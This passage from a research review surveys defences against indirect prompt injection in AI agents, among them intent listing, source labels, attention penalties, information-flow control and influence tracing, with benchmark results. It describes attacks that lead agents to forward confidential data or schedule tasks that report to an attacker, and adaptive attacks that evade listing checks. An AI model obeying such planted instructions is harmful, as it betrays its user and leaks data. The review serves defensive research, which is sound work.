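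The researchers tested the technique on SEP, a benchmark that hides an unrelated instruction in the data for a task. They inserted a first-person sentence stating that the model should follow the instructions in the task block and none in the data block. They compared this with putting a reminder in the prompt. The figures are the share of hidden instructions each model ignored.

| Model | No guidance | Reminder in the prompt | Sentence in the trace | Both |
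|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 62.6% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 36.2% | 31.4% | 43.4% |

Performance on the main task changed by less than one percentage point. Combining the reminder in the prompt with the sentence inserted in the trace worked best in every model. On its own, the inserted sentence worked better than the reminder in two models, equally well in one and worse in QwQ-32B. It should have worked better in all four if models gave far more authority to text in their own reasoning.

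In a separate test with harmful requests, the researchers found that the model's later reasoning drew mainly on its earlier reasoning and little on the prompt, so a sentence inserted into the reasoning received more attention than similar advice in the prompt. A planted request could also receive more attention once an agent has restated it. Sentences inserted in the middle or near the end of the trace had less effect than those at the start. Writing them in the second person instead of the first made little difference, much as replacing "we" and "us" barely weakened the forged reasoning of Ye and colleagues.

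### How IntentGuard works

Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, used this technique to build a defence called IntentGuard. It needs to know in advance which parts of the input are trusted. In the simplest case, these are the system and user messages, and everything that comes from a tool is untrusted. IntentGuard then takes three steps:

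1. The model lists, in its trace, the instructions it intends to follow.
2. A program compares each listed instruction with the input to find out where it came from.
3. If an instruction matches untrusted text, the program either asks the user for confirmation or masks the matching text and runs the model again.

Models often fail to produce a consistent list when the system prompt merely asks for one, so Kang and colleagues use three further methods. One is to start the trace with a sentence saying that the model will repeat its instructions, followed by the opening of a list. In another, when the model writes the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaces it with the start of a revised list, so the model can add or remove instructions if its plan has changed. This replacement also stops an attacker from getting the model to end its reasoning before it has listed anything.

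The third method is to put an example trace in the prompt. In the version that worked best, the model in the example reads a planted request to send an e-mail, decides partway through to carry it out, and adds it to the final list of what it will do. Kang and colleagues chose this example because attackers often try to change a model's plan midway without the change appearing in its list.

To trace each instruction in either list, the program moves a window across the input. The window is half as long as the instruction and advances in steps of an eighth of the instruction's length. At each position, the program measures the overlap between the words in the window and those in the instruction, ignoring word order and repetition. It counts a score of 0.7 or more as a match and treats all matching windows together as the instruction's origin.

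Suppose the agent reading the supplier's report lists the instruction "Forward the customer list to the outside address". This has eight words, so the window covers four words and moves one word at a time. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the score be the share of the window's words that also occur in the listed instruction. If the sentence before the planted request ends with "in June", the program finds:

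| Window in the report | Shared words | Score | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| in June. Forward the | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | No |
| June. Forward the customer | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Forward the customer list | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | Yes |
| list to the outside | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | Yes |

The matching windows cover the whole planted sentence and the word "June". The program masks this region, and the agent restarts with a report that no longer contains the request.

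This method can fail when the agent paraphrases an instruction. If the agent had listed "Send our client contacts to the external recipient", no window in the planted sentence would share more than the words "to" and "the" with it. The highest score would be 0.5, and the program would not connect the instruction to the report.

Kang and colleagues also tried matching by meaning, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. This made almost no difference. On Qwen3-32B, the strongest attack succeeded 9.4% of the time with embeddings and 9.2% with word overlap, and embeddings took more than three times as long. Embeddings should catch more paraphrases, so paraphrase was evidently not a major cause of failure, probably because IntentGuard tells the model to repeat its instructions. Word matching would probably be less reliable on an ordinary trace,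 where the model may paraphrase freely.

### Attackers who know about the list

Kang and colleagues tested IntentGuard on AgentDojo and on Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites. They used attacks with fixed wording and attacks that adapted to the defence. In the strongest adaptive attack, another language model read the agent's reasoning and repeatedly rewrote the planted text so that the agent would carry out the request without listing it. The table gives attack success rates.

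| Benchmark and model | Fixed attack, no defence | Fixed attack, IntentGuard | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, IntentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B | 46.8% | 4.3% | 72.3% | 9.2% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-oss-20b | 49.1% | 5.1% | 73.1% | 10.4% |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3-32B | 46.2% | 5.2% | 100% | 8.5% |
| Mind2Web, gpt-oss-20b | 48.3% | 6.1% | 72.6% | 10.9% |

Two other attacks searched automatically for wording that would make the model skip its reasoning or produce a list that left out the planted request. They succeeded at most 6.4% of the time. By comparison, the adaptive attack succeeded 66% to 67% of the time against PromptArmor, which asks a language model to find and remove injections before the agent reads the text. Kang and colleagues did not test attackers trained with reinforcement learning, which other researchers had recently found to be stronger.

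IntentGuard had little effect on ordinary work. Without an attack, it raised no false alarms and left the task completion rate on AgentDojo unchanged. On Mind2Web, the completion rate fell from 84% to 81% for Qwen3-32B and rose by half a percentage point for gpt-oss-20b.

These results may not carry over to work in which documents are supposed to give instructions. IntentGuard treats every instruction from an untrusted source as malicious, even if the user has asked the agent to complete the tasks in an e-mail. Kang and colleagues argue that the only secure solution is for the user to mark that e-mail as trusted. A programmer would have to do the same for a README file, and the agent would then trust anything an attacker had added to it.

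Asking for a list at both ends of the trace worked better than asking for one at either end alone. Against the adaptive attack on AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B obeyed about 30% of the time with a list only at the start, less than 20% with one only at the end, and less than 10% with both. This fits the evidence from Jia and colleagues that the decision to obey often settles partway through the reasoning, too late for an opening list to include it.

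IntentGuard fails when the model obeys an instruction without listing it. Kang and colleagues compared the instructions Qwen3-32B listed with those it followed under the adaptive attack, counting instructions from both users and attackers.

| | Not listed | Listed |
|---|---|---|
| Not carried out | 64.5% | 5.3% |
| Carried out | 10.9% | 19.3% |

The model carried out 30.2% of the instructions, but more than a third of the ones it carried out never appeared in its lists. The figures combine both kinds of instruction, so they do not show how often the model carried out a planted request without listing it. In the 5.3% of cases where the model listed an instruction but did not carry it out, it had usually tried to and made a mistake in the tool call.

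Kang and colleagues argue that a model must in principle be able to list the instructions in its input perfectly, because it has to identify them somehow in order to follow them. But this step doesn't have to appear in the trace. In the banking run, for example, the agent changed a password without first mentioning the request.

### Restating a request in order to catch it

When the agent lists the planted request among the instructions it intends to follow, it restates the request as a step in its plan. Under the first two views, this is one of the most dangerous forms of restatement. Kang and colleagues accept that risk because the program outside the model is supposed to catch the request. If it does, the agent runs again on the masked report, and the restatement should have no further influence. If the match fails, the agent continues with the attacker's request on its list of tasks.

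Kang and colleagues do not report how often the agent obeys when it makes the list but no program checks it. Making the list could therefore increase obedience by itself, even though the whole system reduces it. The example trace could too, since it shows a model adopting a planted request.

The program must also check the list before the agent acts. A model that can call tools during its reasoning might write a harmless first list and send the file before reaching the point where IntentGuard prompts it for a revised list. To prevent this, the software would have to hold back each tool call until the program had checked an up-to-date list.

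A list of instructions also does little to expose planted facts. The agent can adopt the supplier's 60-day definition of a late delivery while listing the user's request for a summary as its only instruction.

### Labels for each line

In *Robustness via Referencing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) make the model name the source of each instruction it follows, whereas IntentGuard uses a program to trace the source. They had noticed that when models obeyed an injection, their answers sometimes referred to it with phrases such as "For the second instruction". Their defence splits the input into numbered lines and puts the user's instruction on the first. Before each part of its answer, the model must give the number of the line it is responding to and repeat the instruction. A program then deletes every part that does not refer to the first line.

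This defence works on the answer rather than a reasoning trace, but it tests whether models can identify which text they are obeying. Chen and colleagues planted phishing links, advertisements and propaganda in passages for a question-answering task. The line numbers and the filter reduced the attacks' success rate on three small models from 54% to 97% without a defence to at most 4%. The success rate of the most effective attack on GPT-4.1 fell from 98.3% to 1.2%. Splitting the text into lines did not provide this protection by itself.

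Accuracy did not fall on ordinary questions, but it fell by about 1.5 percentage points on average when the models classified the sentiment of film reviews. The prompt also had to include two examples of the required format. Without them, some models did not label their answers properly, so the program deleted correct answers.

Labels written by a model can be wrong. In one case that Chen and colleagues describe, a planted instruction ran across two lines and the model cited only the first. This did no harm, because both lines were untrusted. Citing the user's line would be much worse, and an attacker who knows the numbering can ask the model to do that. Chen and colleagues therefore tested labels chosen at random for each conversation, and the defence remained effective. Random labels are hard for an attacker to guess, but they may not help if the model mistakes the planted request for part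 of the user's instruction and supplies the label for the user's line itself.

*RedVisor* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the model write an analysis before it answers. For each suspicious sentence, the analysis gives the line label, quotes some of the text and explains what is wrong with it. In the supplier's report, it might quote the request to forward the customer list, give its line label, and call it an unauthorised command inside a document. A small trained component writes the analysis and then switches off, and the original model answers with the analysis in its context.

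Before training this component, Liu and colleagues tested how much a correct analysis would help by giving one to each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. None of the five kinds of attack they tried succeeded. In the main experiments, the same kinds of attack succeeded 58% to 77% of the time on these models without a defence.

Each analysis quoted the planted request, and the models still resisted every attack, which is strong evidence that restating such a request need not make a model obey it. But the quotation came with a source and an explicit judgement that the text was an attack. In Hu's experiments on authorisation notes, the word "unverified" protected models more reliably than the name of the source, so the judgement may account for most of the resistance here too.

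When RedVisor had to write the analysis itself, attacks succeeded 0% to 7% of the time, most often when they imitated an earlier conversation. Ordinary answers were only slightly affected. On Llama-3-8B, the share that a judge preferred to a reference answer fell from 87.3% to 85.8%. Models also resisted attacks considerably better when they wrote the analysis without the trained component, so the instruction to inspect the text before answering provides some protection by itself.

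These tests were mostly single questions and answers. Liu and colleagues also ran RedVisor on AgentDojo, but there it only filtered the text before GPT-4o received it, so the result does not show whether an agent becomes safer when its own trace contains labelled quotations.

### Training models to look for planted instructions

A developer can also train a model to carry out this inspection without special software. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) criticises earlier training on ranked instructions for teaching models which response to give but not how to reason about which instruction has priority. Two training methods from January 2026 include that reasoning.

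*Know Thy Enemy* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the first defence, InstruCoT, which has three stages. The model first copies out every instruction it finds without judging any of them, so that it does not overlook one just because it does not resemble a familiar attack. It then decides whether each instruction violates the system prompt and gives a reason. Finally, it states which instructions it will follow and which it will reject.

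Chang and colleagues built 74,810 training examples from three public collections of conversations, using GPT-4.1 to write the planted instructions and the reasoning. The examples include harmless inputs so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. They trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared them with several other defences, including Meta SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, and training on the same examples without the reasoning. The table shows the average share of attacks that the models resisted when the task was to keep to their assigned behaviour.

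| Training | Attack in the user's message | Attack in outside data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 12.4% |
| Meta SecAlign | 51.0% | 85.9% |
| Same examples without reasoning | 53.5% | 60.1% |
| InstruCoT | 91.5% | 93.4% |

The reasoning helped most against an attack that leads gradually from the document's subject to the planted instruction. When this attack appeared in outside data, models trained without the reasoning resisted it 15.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for InstruCoT. Ordinary answers did not get worse. But all the attacks came from earlier work, so the figures do not show how InstruCoT would perform against an attacker who adapted to it.

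InstruCoT also has the model check whether an instruction conflicts with the system prompt, not who wrote it. If the system prompt describes an assistant that manages office mail, forwarding a customer list could be part of its job. The model might then accurately copy out a planted request to forward the list, find no conflict and comply.

*ReasAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to analyse the user's question, identify planted instructions that conflict with it, and continue with the original task. The training examples combine questions about encyclopedia passages with both harmful and harmless planted instructions, so that the model does not learn to look only for dangerous requests. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reasoning in these examples after being told which text was planted and what the correct answer was.

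ReasAlign also searches for better reasoning when the model is in use. At each step, the model writes three possible continuations, and a second model, the judge, selects one. Li and colleagues trained the judge on pairs of traces for the same input, one that stayed with the user's question and one that followed the planted instruction.

To test how much the reasoning helped, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data with only the final answers. Attacks on the SEP benchmark then succeeded 66.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the full method. With reasoning but only one continuation at each step, the figure was 4.6%, so the search contributed only a small part of the improvement. The search also takes a lot of compute, since the number of tokens grows roughly in proportion to the number of continuations. On CyberSecEval2, another security benchmark, attacks succeeded 21.8% of the time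 after training on answers alone and 3.6% with the full method.

On AgentDojo, ReasAlign reduced the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-14B from 14.5% to 2.4%, while Meta SecAlign reduced it to 8.1%. Without attacks, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 27.4% to 24.9%. An agent that fails at most of its ordinary tasks may also fail at some of the attacker's tasks, so these results are weaker evidence than those on question answering.

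Naming the source of an instruction may not be enough. In one example, a user asked for help with the tasks in an e-mail. The e-mail asked for a letter to a job candidate and added that the letter should admit a language model had written it. The benchmark treats the added instruction as planted. The Meta SecAlign model found no task to do, while the ReasAlign model wrote the letter and ignored the addition. Because both instructions came from the same e-mail, a correct source label could not have distinguished them, and the model had to judge which one the user wanted it to follow.

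### Separating attribution from extra reasoning

The comparisons by Chang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues show that training with reasoning works much better than training on the same examples without it. When they reason, the models write more text, list or describe the planted instruction, judge it, and return to the user's task. None of these studies separates the effects of these steps, so we can't tell how much naming the source contributes.

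The experiment in which Liu and colleagues supplied the analysis could be adapted to separate the effect of the line label from that of the judgement. A researcher could keep the quotation and the judgement the same but give the correct line label in one version, a wrong label in another, and no label in a third. If all three versions protected the model equally well, the source would matter little once the text had been judged an attack. A fourth version could keep the correct label and remove the judgement, to test whether the label protects the model by itself.

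Such an experiment would still give the model the correct source, which an agent has to work out for itself. Correct attribution matters most against attacks that disguise their origin. An agent that mistook a planted instruction for a note from the user would repeat the mistake in any label it wrote, but IntentGuard's program could still match the instruction to the tool output.

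## Defences that track sources outside the model's text

Because a model can mislabel what it writes, other defences keep source labels outside the text, where neither the attacker nor the model can change them. The software that assembles the context has access to each token's source, such as the user or a file, so it can easily label the input, but text the model writes itself is harder to label.

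Suppose the agent has read the user's request and the supplier's report, and then writes in its trace, "The customer list also needs to go to the outside address." The software could label this sentence "assistant" because the model wrote it, or "untrusted" because the model had already read untrusted text. It could also try to work out that the sentence came from the report.

### Labelling the model's words as its own

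Some researchers build source labels into the model itself. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a vector to each token's embedding that marks whether the token belongs to the system prompt, the user, outside data or the model's own output. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens by a fixed amount, so the same word has a different representation in a document than in an instruction. Attackers can't imitate either signal by typing. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) points out, however, that they can forge the usual role markers, because these belong to the same vocabulary as all other text.

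Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, also limit how much tokens from one source can draw on tokens from another. They use four labels: system prompt, model output, user and untrusted. Each token enters the model as

*x = token embedding + α × source embedding*

The model learns the number α during training, which keeps the source signal from fading as training changes the token embeddings. In every layer, the attention score between a token *i* and an earlier token *j* is then

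*score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d + B(source of i, source of j)*

The first part is the usual score, which depends only on content. *B* is a table with one entry for each pair of sources. The entries start at zero, except those for a model or user token attending to an untrusted token, which start at a large negative number. Attention weights depend exponentially on these scores, so an entry of −10 would divide an untrusted token's weight by about 22,000 relative to the others. The penalty covers user tokens because a user message that follows the report could otherwise absorb its content and pass it on.

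Zhang and colleagues first trained four open models with up to 8 billion parameters on 105,000 ordinary examples. They then trained the models on another 60,200 examples, 40% of which contained a planted instruction. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B.

| Version of the model | Attacks like those in training | New classification tasks | Mathematics tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.5% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
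| Trained without source labels | 0.8% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Trained with source labels | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with source labels, attention penalty then removed | 72.0% | 89.7% | 67.6% |

Two automated attacks with full access to the model's weights succeeded less than 2% of the time against the defended model, compared with about 50% against the undefended one. The defence mostly preserved the quality of ordinary answers. A judge preferred the defended Llama model to the original in 49% of comparisons, and the defended Mistral model in 43%.

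Without the penalty, the trained model followed planted instructions far more often than the original model did, even though it still had the source embeddings. Training apparently taught it to rely on the penalty to hide planted text rather than to recognise and reject it. This matters because the model's own output is always labelled "assistant", even when it repeats planted text. If the agent restates the request to forward the customer list, later tokens can draw on the copy with no penalty, and the model may have little other resistance to it.

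A strong enough penalty would prevent this by keeping the agent from reading the request. But in the training data and the test that resembled it, only the planted instruction was labelled untrusted. The surrounding document had the same label as the user's message. A real application can't identify which sentence of the supplier's report is planted, so it would have to label the whole report untrusted, and the agent could then barely read what the user wants summarised. The test of ordinary answers would not reveal this problem, because it used general instructions and not untrusted documents.

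Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design also suppresses legitimate content, and suggest a milder penalty for sources of mixed trust. A milder penalty would let the agent read the report, but it would also let the agent restate the planted request under a label that carries no penalty.

### Giving the model's words the least trusted label

Information-flow control is an older approach from computer security. A program outside the model labels data by source and restricts what the labelled data may affect. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents with an operation called a join, written ⊔. Joining two trusted labels gives "trusted", and joining anything with "untrusted" gives "untrusted". Whenever the model writes something,

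*label(response) = label(conversation so far) ⊔ label(tool descriptions)*

The response inherits every label in its context because any token the model reads could affect any token it writes, and the software has no exact way to tell which ones did. In the supplier's report example, the labels develop as follows:

| Step | Label of this step | Label of the conversation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary | Trusted | Trusted |
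| The agent asks to open the report | Trusted | Trusted |
| The report arrives | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| The agent reasons about it | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| The agent asks to send an e-mail | Untrusted | The policy blocks the call |

Costa and colleagues do not model the reasoning trace as a separate message, but the agent writes it from the same context as the tool call, so the trace would get the same label as the call. The label would be the same whether the trace quotes the request, paraphrases it or never mentions it.

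Before each tool call, a program checks the labels against a policy. One policy allows an action with real consequences only if its label is "trusted". Another protects confidentiality by giving each piece of data a list of permitted readers. When the agent combines two documents, only people allowed to read both may read the result. If only employees may read the customer list, this policy stops the agent from sending it to the supplier's outside address, even if the agent has read no instructions except the user's. But the confidentiality policy alone would let a planted request trigger actions that reveal nothing secret.

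In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without policies, and none succeeded once the policies applied. The agent also lost much of its usefulness. Without any attack, it completed these shares of its ordinary tasks:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
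| FIDES, no policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The basic agent's average fell from 84% to 42%. Travel was the exception because its policies let many tools run after the agent had read untrusted text, as long as no confidential information leaked. If a user asked the agent to e-mail a manager a summary of the supplier's report, that e-mail would face the same restriction as the attacker's, since both come from an untrusted context.

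The labels in this test were also unusually precise. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted only if one of AgentDojo's attacks targeted it. A company couldn't know in advance which fields attackers would target, so it would have to mark more of its data as untrusted.

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, use a similar rule but keep a list of sources instead of a single level of trust. Each piece of text *b* has its own source tags τ(*b*) and a record Π(*b*) of all the sources that contributed to it. If the agent derives a new text from several others,

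*Π(new text) = the union of τ(b) and Π(b) over every text b it came from*

This rule is monotone, meaning that deriving a new text can add sources but never remove them. The text of a tool call the model writes inherits the sources of everything in its context. This prevents what Maloyan and Namiot call paraphrase laundering, where an attacker's words pass as trusted because the model has rephrased them. A summary of the conversation inherits the sources of whatever it summarises, so the record of sources also survives compaction.

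An action can go ahead only if every source on its list is trusted or the owner gives one-time approval for that exact action through a separate device. Maloyan and Namiot argue that the check has to happen outside the model because showing the model the labels is not enough. They gave a model a stored note containing an attacker's web address, with markers around it and a security warning, and had the user ask for the health check that the note described. In 19 of 20 attempts, the model set up a scheduled task that reported to the attacker. They provide a proof and working code for part of their design, but have not yet measured how well the design stops attacks or how much useful work it blocks.

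### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

If everything the model writes after reading the report becomes untrusted, one solution is to keep the planning model from reading it. FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues designed, does this. When a tool returns text less trusted than the conversation, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, such as "report_0", so the conversation stays trusted.

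The planning model calls a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the supplier's report. FIDES stores the summary under another name, and the planning model passes that name to the mail tool. The policy can then require that the decision to send an e-mail and the choice of recipient come from a trusted context, while allowing untrusted text in the body. The request to forward the customer list never enters the planning model's context, so the model can't restate it.

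Some plans depend on what a document contains, such as when the user asks the agent to schedule a meeting only if an e-mail requests one. FIDES can restrict the second model's reply to "yes" or "no", which carries at most one bit of information and leaves no room for an instruction. If the planning model opens a variable containing free text instead, FIDES treats the conversation as untrusted and applies the usual restrictions. When FIDES ran without policies to stop the agent from acting after it opened such variables, 21 attacks succeeded.

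Hiding text restored some of the lost usefulness. With policies, FIDES completed 50% of tasks on average, compared with the basic agent's 42%. But even without policies, FIDES completed only 61%, so GPT-4o's poor handling of variables caused much of the remaining loss. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1 raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Many of the banking tasks can't be completed under the policies at all, because they ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid.

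CaMeL, a related design, makes the separation permanent. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes it as giving control of the task and the handling of untrusted data to separate model roles. One model would plan the work from the user's request, and another would read the supplier's report. This protects the plan, but it suits tasks where the planner can choose the steps before the other model reads the documents.

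Neither separation protects the content of the summary. Costa and colleagues note that a planted instruction could still make the second model write an empty summary. That model could also adopt the supplier's definition of a late delivery as one that is 60 days overdue, and the user would then receive a misleading summary in a legitimate e-mail.

### Recovering from too many untrusted labels

Under a monotone rule, an agent that has read one untrusted page stays restricted for the rest of the task. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that further reading cannot lift the restriction, because new text can only add limits. Their system, APPA, offers the agent specific ways around a blocked action.

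In one of these, the agent starts a temporary copy of itself, called a child branch, before it reads the supplier's report. The branch begins with the same labels as the main conversation, and when it opens the report, only the branch becomes untrusted. It then returns its findings in a format fixed in advance, such as a number of late deliveries or a choice from a list. The software discards the rest of the branch, including any reasoning that restated the planted request.

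This format excludes free text, so it can't return the written summary the user wanted. A branch can return free text in other ways, but the text either keeps its untrusted label or has to pass through a cleaning program that the operator has approved. A false value can also pass the format check. For example, a branch that accepted the 60-day definition could report zero late deliveries. Kravchenko and colleagues leave it to whoever sets up the system to decide whether to trust such values.

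The agent can also ask a person or an approved program to permit one exact call. The approval does not change any labels or extend to later calls, so approving an e-mail to the manager would not let the agent send one to the supplier.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three recent models, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. In their own set of office scenarios, APPA completed 87% to 91% of tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, removing child branches reduced completion from 88% to 56.5%, and removing the suggested ways around a block reduced it to 35%. No attack succeeded in either case, so these features helped APPA complete tasks but were not what stopped the attacks.

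Two versions of FIDES they built for comparison completed 36% to 46% of the office tasks and let 26% to 35% of attacks through. These versions lacked rules for exact recipients, required approvals and the order of steps, all of which the scenarios tested. The gap therefore reflects the missing rules more than differences in how the two systems label text. On a separate public benchmark, APPA completed 64% to 77% of tasks. With one model and ordinary prompts, it completed fewer tasks than one of the FIDES versions because it did worse on those involving stored memories.

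### Tracing which text had influence

A more precise label would identify which source affected the text. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) try to identify that source with NeuroTaint, a program that examines an agent's records after a run. The records include the reasoning trace, stored memories and every tool call. NeuroTaint looks for signs that untrusted text affected each sensitive call, such as one that sends an e-mail.

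NeuroTaint first looks for the outside text itself in the call. It adds a unique code to that text and searches the call for the code, then for shared strings of characters and similar meaning. Comparing meaning can link "Send our client contacts to the external recipient" to the planted request even though they share few words, which IntentGuard's word matching would miss. NeuroTaint also compares the call with small sections of a document, because one planted sentence barely affects the overall meaning of a long report.

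If none of these tests finds a match, NeuroTaint prompts a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made this call if the report had contained nothing relevant. This can reveal influence that leaves no matching text, as when a web page makes the agent choose a different tool. But the judgment is only a prediction, and the model rates its own confidence. Jia and colleagues' method gives firmer evidence because it actually reruns the agent.

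Cai and colleagues built 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted text was supposed to influence a sensitive call. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms, while their version of FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. Most of the cases NeuroTaint missed involved text that had been repeatedly paraphrased or stored in memory. Most of its false alarms came from calls that were only about the same subject as the untrusted text.

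This comparison favours NeuroTaint because the scenarios follow the kinds of influence it was designed to find, and their labels record the intended influence, not a measured effect on the agent. The FIDES results are also hard to reconcile with the join rule. Under that rule, every call the basic agent makes after reading untrusted text in the same session counts as untrusted, so the rule should produce many false alarms but miss nothing within a session. The misses within sessions probably result from how Cai and colleagues implemented FIDES. On two existing benchmarks, which count unsafe actions instead of influence, NeuroTaint and FIDES scored almost the same.

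A restatement can also hide the original source from a counterfactual test. In NeuroTaint's test, a judging model considers what the agent would have done if the supplier's report were replaced with neutral text and the rest of the agent's history stayed the same. If the trace still restates the request to forward the customer list, the judging model could reasonably answer that the agent would have sent the e-mail anyway, and the test would miss the report's influence.

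*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this weakness in simpler tests that remove one piece of the input and measure the change in the output. When the input contained the same content twice, these tests scored between 54 and 69 at identifying which parts the model had used, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Sightline scored at least 99. It measures how strongly the output attends to each part of the input. Because models also attend to text they don't use, it is trained on labelled examples to recognise which patterns of attention indicate real use.

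Sightline can limit the share of real influences it misses. With the limit set at 1%, it missed about 1% and removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. In an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past a policy that used the remaining ones. But the limit holds only on average and assumes that new inputs resemble the ones used to set it. Attackers have an incentive to write text that differs from those inputs, so the limit may not hold for planted requests.

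*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures a passage's influence by slightly changing its embeddings and calculating how much the model's next-token probabilities change. In one example, an agent obeyed an order planted in an applicant's CV to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The order had an estimated influence of 82 bits on the recommendation, compared with 27 bits for the system prompt that set out the hiring criteria.

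The method found nearly all the attacks in its tests, but Xu and colleagues point out that such measures of influence shrink in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the token the model writes. When the model is 99% certain of a token, only a hundredth of the signal is left. If an agent has made forwarding the customer list a firm step in its plan, it might write the tool call with near certainty, and the report's influence on that call would then seem negligible.

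### Limiting actions and protecting reasoning

Most of these defences are meant to prevent harm even if planted text misleads the model. Only some keep the text out of the reasoning that controls the agent.

| Defence | Can the planner's reasoning restate the planted request? | What happens to a harmful tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' source labels | Rarely, if the penalty is strong | Nothing outside the model stops it |
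| Basic agent with joined labels | Yes | The policy blocks it |
| FIDES with variables | Only if the planner opens the text | The policy blocks it |
| CaMeL | No, because another model reads the report | The report cannot change the plan |
| Maloyan and Namiot's gate | Yes | The gate blocks it unless the owner approves |
| APPA with a child branch | Only inside the branch | The policy blocks it unless an authority approves |
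| NeuroTaint | Yes | An auditor can find it afterwards |

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system in which a fixed program chooses every outside action from trusted inputs alone. A proof covers this part, but Shkolnikov could only measure how well the model's text resists planted instructions. With Gemma 4 26B, the share of attacks the system withstood rose from 27% to 94%, then fell to 87% against attackers who adapted. Prompting also raised the rate at which the system attributed facts from less trusted sources from 0% to 92%. Such attribution could help with a claim like the supplier's 60-day definition, which no rule about actions would catch.

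No published system appears to label individual restated passages while the model is still reasoning. The join rule gives the whole trace one label, Sightline labels a complete output, and NeuroTaint examines tool calls after the run. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found no benchmark that tests the complete chain from source to outcome. They also warn that a record of influence doesn't show that the influence was justified. Some influence is legitimate, since a summary of the supplier's report should depend on the report.

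Existing tools could be combined to label restatements as the agent writes them. Zhang and colleagues' model accepts a separate label for every token, so a matching program could change the label of a copied request from "assistant" to "untrusted". The program would have to recognise paraphrases and relabel them before they influence the next few words.

Relabelling could also remove a protection. If the agent writes, "The report contains a request for the customer list, but the user never approved this," the attention penalty would hide the first half of the sentence from the agent as it continues writing. The agent would still see its objection but not what it was objecting to, and might not be able to warn the user. A better design would let the agent keep reading the quotation without treating it as an instruction. Zhang and colleagues' source embeddings did not achieve this by themselves,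 since the model usually obeyed planted instructions once the attention penalty was removed.
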